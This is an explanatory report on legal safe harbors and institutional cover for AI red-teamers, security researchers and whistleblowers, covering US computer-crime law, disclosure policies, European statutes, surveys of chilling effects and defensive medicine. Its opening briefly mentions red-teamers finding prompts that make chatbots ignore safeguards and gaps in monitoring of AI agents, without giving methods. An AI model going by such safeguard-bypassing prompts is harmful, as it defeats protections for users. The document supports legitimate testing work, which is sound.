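# Legal safe harbors and institutional protection for people who test AI systems and report their problems

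## Who takes a risk by testing an AI system, and what can protect them

Both AI developers and people outside those companies test AI systems for dangerous behavior. Much of this work is red-teaming, which means trying to find a system's weaknesses by making it fail or misbehave. Red-teamers have found prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, and gaps in the software a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. Such findings help developers fix their products and help governments judge them. Testers can also put themselves at risk, because a test may break the developer's rules, and a report may embarrass the company that employs them, pays for their work or gives them access.

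Legal safe harbors and institutional protection are two ways to reduce that risk. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that people will not be punished for conduct that meets stated conditions. A legal safe harbor protects them from lawsuits or prosecution, while a technical safe harbor is a company's commitment not to suspend or block the accounts of good-faith researchers. Institutional protection, or institutional cover, means that an organization supports the individual with a mandate, a contract, a legal defense or a secure job. Computer security, medicine and finance have used such arrangements for longer, and AI companies and legislators are now borrowing from them.

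Both kinds of safe harbor aim to prevent a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful work because they fear punishment. Chilling is hard to measure because tests that nobody ran leave no record. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies adopt both kinds, and they gathered accounts of chilling from their own circle. Researchers waited for somebody else to go first and then copied what that person had done. Some picked milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or shared findings with close contacts instead of publishing them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone whom fear had stopped altogether, so it gives an idea of how researchers act when they are cautious but not of how widespread that caution is.

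### Three people and what they can lose

Outside researchers use ordinary accounts, so the developer's terms of service apply to them. In early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller companies prohibited much of what red-teamers do, according to Longpre and colleagues. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such terms as suppressing outside safety research through the threat of bans or legal action. A developer can ban a researcher without going to court, and often gives no explanation. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Unrefunded fees ran to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Losing an account may do more harm by disrupting all the other research that depended on it.

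Security research can trigger a ban even when it doesn't target an AI model. In October 2026 a security researcher who posts as log4j used OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer his own Samsung television, which means working out how its software functions from the finished product. OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse", the same enforcement a red-teamer would face, and he lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days later the company apologized and restored his access, according to the Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026). An OpenAI engineer called such blocks "mostly accidental" and attributed them to "difficult decision boundaries", according to *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026).

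A developer can also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are crimes, so a researcher could in principle face prosecution and prison. The legal threats against researchers that Longpre and colleagues cite mostly involve work on computer security and social media. For AI red-teaming, they could document mainly account suspensions.

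A contracted evaluator works for an organization outside the developer, but with the developer's permission. In the most intensive form, the embedded assessment, the developer gives outsiders employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. Evaluators who stay within the agreed scope face little risk from the terms of service. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. The developer can retaliate by cutting off access or alleging a breach of confidentiality. The evaluator's own organization may also retaliate if it wants to keep its client, and the paper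 calls for protection against both.

This pressure can work without an explicit threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who controlled the computing power, model access and funding in twelve African AI evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control those resources never reached more than partial independence on the study's scale. Whoever supplies access can withdraw it, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid findings that might lead to their losing it.

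An employee who finds a problem depends on the developer for a salary, a position and probably a reference. The developer can take all of these away and can sue over confidential information. The best figures on what happens to people who report problems come from outside AI. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied up to 1,168 people who had filed suits under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. The employee reported being fired in more than a third of the cases, and only 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation by the firm. The study estimated income from the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. By that measure, whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent ($5,500 to $6,500) lower than that of similar colleagues one, five and ten years after the suit. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss,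 and managers hardly any.

An older study points the same way. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In a working version that the consultancy Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quoted, 82 percent of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower included an allegation that the person was fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and they come from disputes serious enough to reach a court or the press. Neither study covers employees who told a manager about a bug and saw it fixed. A contested example from frontier AI is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. The company attributed the dismissals to mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers attributed them to their concern for safety,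 according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### Kinds of protection

The quickest protection to create is a developer's promise not to sue or ban anyone who follows its published testing rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that this requires no legislation. But the promise binds only that developer, so a copyright owner or another firm can still sue, and no company can waive criminal liability. A contract can give a particular evaluator similar assurance, usually with more detail about which tests are covered and who may publish what.

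A statute can bind everyone. It can grant immunity, which means a person bears no liability for specified conduct. It can also create an anti-retaliation right, which forbids an employer to retaliate against someone for making a report. A report covered by this right is called a protected disclosure.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, which roughly means testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. A legal commentary on JD Supra cautioned that researchers could not take this as a firm assurance, because the policy doesn't affect civil suits under the same law.

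Indemnity is a promise by one party to pay another's legal costs or damages. Writers on AI policy sometimes confuse it with a safe harbor, which is meant to prevent the lawsuit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that a safe harbor would "indemnify" safety research, but a company that agrees not to sue a researcher owes the researcher nothing if someone else sues. An employer or a university can give more practical help by providing a lawyer and continuing to pay a salary during a dispute, and a developer may be more reluctant to challenge a well-known institution. But a university cannot reopen an account that a developer has closed, and a researcher with no affiliation has no institution to provide this support.

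When a protection takes effect matters as much as its form. Immunity and a commitment not to ban testers prevent punishment, while reinstatement, back pay and damages remedy it afterwards, sometimes long afterwards. National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face* describes a survey in which 72 percent of the employees who suffered retaliation said it came within three weeks of their first report. Few lawsuits end that quickly. The prospect of paying compensation can also deter an employer from retaliating, but that depends on how often claims succeed and whether the sums are large enough to matter to the employer.

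A reward can also outweigh a whistleblower's lost income. Dey and colleagues calculate that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000. Ten years of the income gap that the researchers measured would add up to roughly $55,000 to $65,000. These are averages, though, and an employee has to decide whether to report without knowing whether their own reward will exceed their loss.

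### A rule for the decision

A simple rule puts these pieces together. A person tests or reports if

B > p × C + A

where B is the expected benefit as that person values it, p is the chance of a punishment such as a lawsuit or a dismissal, C is what the punishment would cost, and A is the expected cost of lost access: the chance of losing it times what it is worth. If several punishments threaten, each adds its own p × C.

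The benefit of finding a dangerous flaw goes mostly to other people, so B can be small even when the finding is very valuable to the public. ProMarket, summarizing an early version of the study by Dyck and colleagues, reports that whistleblowers often stand to lose much more than they gain. The published study found that differences in access to information, and in monetary and reputational incentives, help to explain who exposes fraud, roughly as the rule would predict. People do not actually decide by arithmetic, and they act on what they believe p to be, so a vague prohibition can deter researchers even if the company hardly ever enforces it.

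In this example with invented numbers, an outside researcher and an employee are each considering whether to disclose a flaw, and each sees a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $100,000. The researcher also fears being banned, and the employee fears being fired. The cost of being fired already includes the loss of access, so A is zero for the employee.

| Invented figures | Outside researcher | Employee |
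|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit (B) | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Lawsuit | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 |
| Ban or dismissal | 20% × $20,000 = $4,000 | 30% × $150,000 = $45,000 |
| Expected loss, no protection | $5,000 | $46,000 |
| Expected loss after a promise not to sue | $4,000 | $45,000 |

Without protection, the researcher and the employee both stay silent. They still do so if the developer promises not to sue and they believe it, because the promise removes $1,000 of expected loss but leaves the risk that worried them, which is a ban for the researcher and dismissal for the employee. If the developer instead makes a commitment that cuts the chance of a ban from 20 to 5 percent, the researcher's expected loss falls to $2,000, even with the threat of a lawsuit still in place, and the test goes ahead. For the employee to speak up, the chance of dismissal would have to drop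 below 6 percent. A right to compensation for half the loss would not be enough, because it would still leave an expected loss of $22,500 from dismissal against a benefit of $10,000.

The protection has to match the punishment that a tester expects. Someone whose main fear is a ruinous lawsuit, for example, gains a lot from a promise not to sue.

### When protection goes too far

Anything that makes testing easier for careful people also makes it easier for careless and malicious ones. Someone checking a model's safeguards can ask the same question about dangerous biology as someone who wants the answer. A job title isn't enough to tell them apart. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* is about people who were researchers. Longpre and colleagues identify telling these users apart as the main difficulty for any technical safe harbor.

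Developers also have other legitimate interests. Evaluators who work inside a company will see trade secrets, some by accident, and a test on live monitoring systems can set off false alarms or disrupt other people's work. A report with too much detail can reveal a vulnerability to attackers. Charnock and colleagues would therefore end protection for evaluators who go beyond the agreed scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* rejects blanket immunity and would protect only testers who disclose responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information.

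Conditions like these seem hard to avoid, but they weaken the assurance. If someone decides only after the test whether the tester met them, the tester can't be sure of protection beforehand, and p never reaches zero. It therefore matters a lot who decides. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had policies that offered researchers protection, but under those policies the companies kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

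Five questions therefore apply to any protection, in AI or elsewhere:

1. Whom does it protect? A right that belongs to employees may do nothing for a contractor or for a stranger with an account.
2. Against whom? The developer, an employer, a prosecutor and an unrelated company can each do a different kind of harm.
3. For what conduct? Finding a flaw, telling the developer about it and publishing it are separate acts, and a rule may cover one of them alone.
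4. Who judges good faith, and does that judge have a stake in the answer?
5. Did behavior measurably change? The number of companies that adopt a policy does not answer this. It takes evidence that people ran tests or made reports that they would otherwise have dropped.

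## Security researchers and the promise not to sue

Outsiders have tested software without an invitation for decades. In the late 1980s and 1990s they shared the flaws they found through email lists and online magazines, and argued about how much to publish and when. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes coordinated disclosure, which the field now regards as best practice, in which a researcher tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The older alternative, full disclosure, means publishing everything at once, which may let attackers exploit the flaw before anyone can fix it.

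Software companies had a practical reason to tolerate this work. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports that outside researchers find the vast majority of critical vulnerabilities. But they could still be sued or prosecuted. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be A Crime* traces their fear largely to two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

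### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed the first federal computer-crime law in 1984 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) two years later. The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. This prohibition originally covered only certain financial information, but it now applies to practically any computer connected to the internet, with penalties of up to ten years in prison.

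The act creates a difficulty for researchers because it doesn't define "authorization". Someone who looks for flaws in a company's website usually hasn't asked for permission, and the site's terms of service may forbid the attempt. If breaking those terms makes access unauthorized, a company can make a test a federal crime by forbidding it in its terms. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether people who have access to information break the law by using it for a forbidden purpose.

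The U.S. Supreme Court settled that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3, holding that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter files, databases, or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The majority compared this to a gate that is either up or down. Under this reading, a bad motive does not turn otherwise permitted access into a violation.

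The majority added that the government's broader reading would have criminalized "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on an employer's computer. In dissent, Justice Thomas compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride.

A group of security researchers had filed a brief supporting Van Buren, while Voatz, which makes a mobile voting app, filed one for the government. The decision helped the researchers less than they might have hoped. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can put an area off limits or whether a contract can too. Much security research also consists of showing that technical barriers can be bypassed, and *Van Buren* offers little protection to a researcher who gets past a faulty login page into an area the company meant to keep closed. The decision does more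 for someone who breaks a website's terms while staying inside their own account. It may also limit civil suits, since a plaintiff must have suffered "damage" or "loss", and the Court read both words as referring to technological harms such as corrupted files.

### What the Justice Department promised

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy deals with security researchers directly. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the section of the department's manual that contains the policy, says that prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The previous policy, from 2014, said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" when someone had merely broken a website's terms of service.

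The definition has three parts. The person must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. And they must use what they learn primarily to improve the security or safety of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of the people who use them. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call their work research.

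This policy guides only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors, foreign governments and companies can ignore it. Defendants cannot enforce it in court, and a later administration can rewrite it. Once a researcher has received and understood a clear cease-and-desist letter from a company, the department will treat any further access as unauthorized, though good faith would still count against bringing charges.

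It's hard to say how much the policy changed. When the Department of Justice announced it, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. If that is right, there were few prosecutions to prevent, and the policy could help mainly by lowering the risk researchers believed they faced. But the courts had reason to distrust such assurances. In *Van Buren*, the majority noted that the government claimed to have prosecuted only serious misuse, and that the other side had cited cases that contradicted this.

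### Breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the DMCA was originally meant to protect media publishers, but software is also copyrighted, and a researcher often has to get around a digital lock to examine it. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues recall the most famous dispute, which began in 2000. Legal threats under the act led Princeton researchers to withdraw a paper that a conference had already accepted.

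Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from the ban on breaking digital locks, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) welcomed the first broad exemption for security research. Its many conditions required researchers to use a lawfully acquired device from one of the listed categories, work in a "controlled environment", and comply with all other applicable laws, including the CFAA. A researcher who violated the CFAA could therefore also lose protection under copyright law.

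Halderman and Edward Felten, who had led the Princeton team that withdrew its paper, asked the Copyright Office to remove these limits. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices and allowed research on other people's computers and networks if the owner or operator agreed. The Librarian also removed the word "controlled." According to the security company Rapid7 (2018), this was meant to make it easier to test in live environments, as long as they were still safe. But the condition about other laws remained (TLPC, *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*).

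In 2021 the Librarian replaced that condition with a warning that the exemption is no defense under any other law. The exemption protects breaking a lock for research, but not distributing tools for breaking locks. It expires every three years unless the Librarian renews it, and in 2024 the Librarian refused to add an exemption for AI research.

### A disclosure policy, clause by clause

Companies can remove part of the remaining risk themselves. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organization states what outsiders may test, how they should report what they find, and what it promises in return. A bug bounty program also pays for useful reports. HackerOne runs both kinds of program for other organizations and offers them a standard legal promise, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Each organization writes the rest of its policy. In 2022 HackerOne only encouraged its customers to adopt the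 standard text, but new programs now get it by default. HackerOne has also added a separate version for AI research.

The policy's scope is the list of websites, apps or devices that researchers may test. Adopting the safe harbor doesn't expand this list. A shop might include its own website, for example, but leave out the payment page that another company runs for it. A researcher who follows a flaw from the website to the payment page is then testing outside the scope, perhaps without noticing.

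The organization declares that it authorizes good-faith security research, as the Justice Department defines it. The CFAA punishes access without authorization, so the owner's consent removes something that a prosecutor would have to prove. The Justice Department's manual also rules out a charge of access "without authorization" if someone with the power to permit the access had done so.

In a waiver of claims, the organization promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, even if the researcher bypassed its technical protections. It also sets aside any terms of service that conflict with this promise. If somebody else sues, the organization promises to make it known that the research was in good faith. That could help in court, but the organization doesn't indemnify the researcher, who still has to pay any legal fees.

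HackerOne recommends that this protection apply automatically, without requiring researchers to accept terms when they submit a report. Otherwise researchers can't be sure that the work they did before submitting is protected. HackerOne also says that an organization should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. These are good limits on the organization's power to judge, but HackerOne provides no independent judge. If the two sides disagree, it refers them to "common security research best practices", which they may also interpret differently.

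The policy gives an address or form for reports and describes what a useful report contains. It may also set a deadline for the organization's first reply. Researchers care about getting a reply. In a 2016 US government survey, 70 percent expected a company to communicate with them in return for a report, while only 15 percent expected money.

Most disclosure policies ask researchers not to publish until the organization has fixed the flaw or a set period, often 90 days, has passed. Some companies want much more control. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had researchers ask companies for permission to test their products. One company wanted written notice at least 60 days before publication, and another claimed sole discretion over what the researchers could publish. If a company can block publication, the researcher may be safe from a lawsuit while the public never learns about the flaw.

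These clauses do not bind third parties or prosecutors. A cloud provider that hosts the system, or a supplier whose software runs on it, can still sue. HackerOne warns researchers about this in its safe harbor. The company can make prosecution less likely by authorizing the research and declining to complain, but the prosecutor decides whether to bring charges.

### Protection by statute

Belgium closed some of these gaps with a law that took effect in February 2023 and is now part of its 2024 cybersecurity act. A researcher who meets the law's conditions does not commit the hacking offenses it lists, even if the organization never gave permission and has no disclosure policy. The researcher must not intend to defraud or harm, and must do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. The 2024 act requires researchers to send the organization and Belgium's national cybersecurity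 center a short notice within 24 hours of the discovery and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish without the center's consent.

Portugal followed with a decree-law in December 2025. It exempts researchers from punishment for acts such as illegal access if their only aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them. They must report promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, and within ten days of the fix they must delete any data they obtained. The law rules out methods such as phishing and attacks that overload a service, and it denies protection to people seeking financial gain beyond their normal professional pay.

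These laws bind prosecutors, and they cover organizations that would never have adopted a policy. In exchange, researchers must meet strict deadlines, and in Belgium a public authority controls publication. A researcher who reports a day late may have no protection. A flaw can also affect systems in several countries, and a Belgian exemption doesn't stop a prosecutor in the United States. No study appears to have examined whether researchers in either country now test more, and the Portuguese law is too recent for one.

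### How much fear remained

Legal threats continued after disclosure policies became common. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, an American researcher, told the drone maker DJI that private security keys were exposed in public code. DJI had recently announced a bug bounty but had not published its full terms. It offered him $30,000 with an agreement that he thought left him unprotected. It then sent him a letter raising possible claims under the CFAA. Finisterre turned down the money and published his account. The case shows why HackerOne wants protection to apply before a researcher submits anything.

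Three surveys give some idea of how common such fears are. The 2016 survey mentioned above, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, collected online answers from 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States. It came from a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. When asked what made them hesitate to report a flaw, 60 percent chose the possibility of a legal threat. But 92 percent usually reported to the company or to a coordinating organization, and only 4 percent usually told nobody.

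So most of these people were worried but reported anyway. The question covered only flaws they had already found, so the answers give no information about tests they never ran. The working group recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal networks, and expected them to be unusually familiar with disclosure.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked more directly about research that people had given up. They invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and got usable answers from 110. Over 38 percent agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. About half had feared legal action at some point, and roughly a quarter of the whole sample had dropped or changed a project because of that fear. One respondent wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Companies had threatened 22 percent with legal action, but only two people had been defendants in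 court.

The survey also asked about four other reasons for avoiding a target, such as a lack of data or time. On average, respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had stopped them as to agree strongly that one of the other reasons had. This is probably the best evidence of a chilling effect in security research. But only 8 percent of those invited completed the survey, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. Some answers also seem inconsistent, since a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal concerns had led them to avoid a target.

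The most recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists and ran from December 2025 to January 2026. Of the researchers, 52 percent had received a legal threat. Among the researchers and journalists who had been threatened, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Some of the others said their employer had made the decision in order to avoid a lawsuit, and some had no employer or lawyer to support them. An institution could therefore pay for a researcher's defense or give in on the researcher's behalf.

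Doe and Whittaker's survey shows that threats were still a familiar experience years after *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's policy. One of the two received a legal threat letter while the survey was running. But they recruited through their own websites and social media, and people who had received threats had more reason to respond, so it would be wrong to conclude that threats rose from 22 to 52 percent in under a decade.

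### Who gets permission

Researchers could avoid much of this risk by getting permission first. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how well that works. Two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, wrote to 75 companies that make consumer electronics or software. They asked each company for permission to test one product and, if necessary, to get around its security. The team assigned companies to the researchers largely at random, so differences in the answers should mostly reflect who was asking.

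The academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, excluding companies that may never have received the request and a few exchanges the team broke off. The independent researchers got it from 2 of 20, and most of the others never answered. Companies with a published disclosure policy seemed more willing to agree, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

This is strong evidence that institutional cover helps, although only four people sent the requests. A university's name helped even though no rule obliged companies to treat academics better. Three other researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies that they or their staff dealt with, some of which helped fund their projects. These two were worried about losing money and access, and a promise not to sue would not have protected either.

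### Did protection lead to more testing?

In 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a directive, BOD 20-01, that required civilian federal agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and eventually extend it to all their internet-accessible systems. Agencies had to promise not to pursue legal action over research that they judged to be a good-faith effort to follow the policy. They could ask researchers to delay publication for a reasonable time, but could not otherwise restrict it.

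Before the directive, many agencies had no formal way to receive reports from outsiders and no plan for handling them, according to CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023). So CISA also set up a shared platform to receive and sort reports. According to The Record, the platform took in more than 1,300 valid reports in the 18 months after it opened in July 2021; in 2023 it received 7,058 submissions, of which 1,094 were valid, and agencies fixed 872 vulnerabilities.

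Bugcrowd's *CISA's VDP Platform Annual Report Explained* describes the 2023 submission total as a 132 percent increase over the previous year. Valid reports grew much more slowly. They averaged roughly 870 a year over the platform's first 18 months, and the 2023 figure was only about a quarter higher. Eleven more agency programs joined in 2023, which could account for some or all of that increase. Submission counts can rise because more people send poor reports, and about 85 percent of the 2023 submissions were not valid.

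Agencies received hundreds of valid reports a year through a channel that typically paid nothing. Payment can't have been the main attraction for most of these researchers, though some may have wanted experience or a reputation that would earn them money elsewhere. The effect of the legal promise is harder to separate from that of the new reporting channel, because many agencies introduced both at about the same time. A researcher who had found a flaw in an agency's website in 2019 might have kept quiet out of fear of legal action or because they didn't know whom to tell.

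Bugcrowd, which helps run the platform, reports that agencies using it received an average of 155 more reports than agencies that did not. Every agency under the directive had to publish a policy and make the legal promise, so the promise alone can't explain the gap. A convenient and well-publicized channel might explain it, but agencies chose whether to join, and those that did may have had more websites to test or more interest in hearing about flaws. Bugcrowd also has a commercial interest in the result.

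Bug bounties add payment to legal permission. In spring 2016 the US Defense Department invited the public to attack some of its websites in a program called Hack the Pentagon. About 1,400 people registered, more than 250 submitted a report, and 138 reports qualified for a reward. The program offered legal permission, money, a place to send reports and a lot of publicity all at once, so we can't tell from the turnout which of these attracted people. Later that year the department opened a permanent disclosure program without payment, and by March 2024 it had processed 50,000 reports. This again suggests that researchers will do a lot of work for free once they have permission and somewhere to send the results.

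Research on bounties suggests that money matters less than one might expect. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimates from HackerOne's data that a 10 percent increase in payments brings in about 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. But every program in such data already invites researchers to test its systems, so we can learn little from the estimate about how many people would take part if they risked a lawsuit.

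A better test would change only the legal promise. HackerOne could have introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor to existing programs at randomly chosen times when it made it the default, without changing their scope or payments. If programs that had just adopted it received more valid reports, or more reports from cautious newcomers, than programs still waiting, the promise would be the likely cause. No published study appears to have done this.

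Without such a comparison group, the case for a promise not to sue rests on two weaker findings. A substantial minority of researchers say that fear of legal action has stopped them from testing something, and many people report flaws without pay when an organization both permits the work and makes reporting easy. Protection seems likely to lead to some more testing, but nobody has measured how much, and at least part of the increase in reports probably came from giving researchers somewhere to send them.

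## Doctors, malpractice suits and defensive medicine

The effect of legal risk is much easier to measure in doctors than in security researchers. Hospital records list each patient's care, US states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, and members of the US armed forces cannot sue over care in military hospitals. Researchers can therefore compare how doctors act under higher and lower legal risk.

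To win a malpractice suit in the United States, a patient must show that the doctor had a duty to treat them and fell short of professional standards, and that this caused an injury that a court can compensate. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31 percent of US physicians have been sued for malpractice. By contrast, hardly any of the security researchers whom Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed had been defendants in court. More than 70 percent of malpractice suits end without a payment, and most doctors carry insurance. In the rule B > p × C + A, doctors therefore face a high p, but their C is largely stress, lost time and damage to their reputation.

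### Extra care and avoided care

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor orders or avoids to reduce the risk of a lawsuit rather than to benefit the patient. A doctor might send a patient with an ordinary headache for a brain scan so that no lawyer can later ask why there wasn't one. Researchers call this positive defensive medicine. In negative defensive medicine, or avoidance behavior, a surgeon might stop performing a risky operation or turn away a patient who seems likely to sue.

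Doctors can hurt patients both by ordering unnecessary tests and by declining to treat them. An unnecessary scan may turn up something harmless that leads to surgery, and a patient whom one surgeon turns away may wait a long time for another. Avoidance is much harder to measure, because hospital records include the scan but usually not the operation a surgeon declined to perform. It is also the closest parallel to a researcher's decision to stay away from a hazardous topic.

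### What doctors say they do

In May 2003 David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania physicians in six specialties with a high risk of malpractice claims, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. According to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*, they wanted to know whether turmoil in the insurance market was making doctors more defensive. Ninety-three percent said they practiced defensive medicine, a result that later papers such as *Defensive Medicine in Israel* cite. Forty-two percent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications. In *Effects of a Malpractice Crisis on Specialist Supply and Patient Access*, Mello, Studdert and colleagues concluded from a survey of 824 Pennsylvania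 specialists that the legal environment was affecting both the supply of specialists and their willingness to perform high-risk procedures.

These doctors were under unusual pressure. *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* reports that several insurers had recently left Pennsylvania and the others had raised their premiums dramatically. The study's funder, Pew Charitable Trusts, says in its summary, *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), that the findings apply to the physicians who pay the most for liability insurance. The 93 percent figure therefore can't be generalized to all doctors. It also doesn't measure what share of these doctors' care was defensive.

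Other surveys also find that doctors report ordering extra tests and referrals more often than avoiding patients or procedures. In *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, 55 percent of doctors admitted to making unnecessary referrals, 21 percent to avoiding high-risk procedures and 9 percent to refusing high-risk patients. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 282 physicians who had recently faced a claim. About 36 percent said they now ordered more tests, while 22 percent said they avoided certain patients and 20 percent certain procedures. Avoidance may be less common, or doctors may be more reluctant to admit it.

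Doctors' stated fear of lawsuits also varies little with their actual legal risk. *Defensive Medicine*, a clinical review, reports that 68 percent of physicians in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practiced defensive medicine, compared with 64 percent in the five states with the lowest. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, a 2020 editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes physicians' understanding of the law as incomplete and unresponsive to real differences in risk. A legislature can therefore reduce the chance of a lawsuit without doctors noticing, at least for a while.

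Records of what doctors did can differ from what doctors say. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* compared US states between 2008 and 2017 and found that emergency departments admitted more patients with lower-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. This correlation is consistent with defensive medicine, but states with more claims may also differ in other ways that affect admissions.

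### When states limited lawsuits

During the malpractice crises of the 1970s and 1980s, many states made suits harder to win or less lucrative. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan used these reforms to study how doctors respond to a change in legal risk. They compared how care changed in states that adopted reforms between 1985 and 1990 and in states that didn't. They studied elderly patients with serious heart disease on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. According to a Hoover Institution book, the patients were in the hospital for either a new heart attack or a new case of ischemic heart disease, a milder form of the same illness.

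Reforms that directly reduced malpractice pressure on doctors, such as limits on damages, lowered medical spending by 5 to 9 percent without substantially changing mortality or complications. Some of the earlier care was therefore probably defensive.

Later studies found smaller or less consistent effects. Courtemanche and Garuccio's review reports that Sloan and Shadle (2009) found no detectable effect of such reforms on Medicare payments for heart attacks, breast cancer, stroke or diabetes. Moghtaderi and colleagues (2019) found that after states capped non-economic damages, which compensate for harms such as pain and suffering, doctors performed fewer stent and bypass procedures, but spending on imaging and laboratory work rose. Waxman and colleagues (2014) studied three states that had made it harder to prove malpractice in emergency care. They found no effect on diagnostic services,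 and charges per visit fell only in Georgia. Ellenbogen and colleagues (2024) also found that a damage cap had no effect on diagnostic services.

This is surprising, because unnecessary tests are the standard example of defensive medicine. Moghtaderi and colleagues suggest that doctors who feel safer may tolerate more uncertainty about treatment, which can lead them to choose either cheaper or more expensive care. A simpler explanation may be that a cap only limits damages, and insurance already covers most of those. Doctors can still be sued, and they still face much of the stress and embarrassment that made a suit frightening.

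Courtemanche and Garuccio's January 2026 review is the most recent overview and covers more than 100 findings. It concludes that caps reduce overall health care use and spending in at least some settings, with no clear change in diagnostic testing. The review counts findings without pooling them into one estimate, which is a weakness because an imprecise study can miss a real effect. Its other weakness is that a grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from limits on malpractice suits, supported the work.

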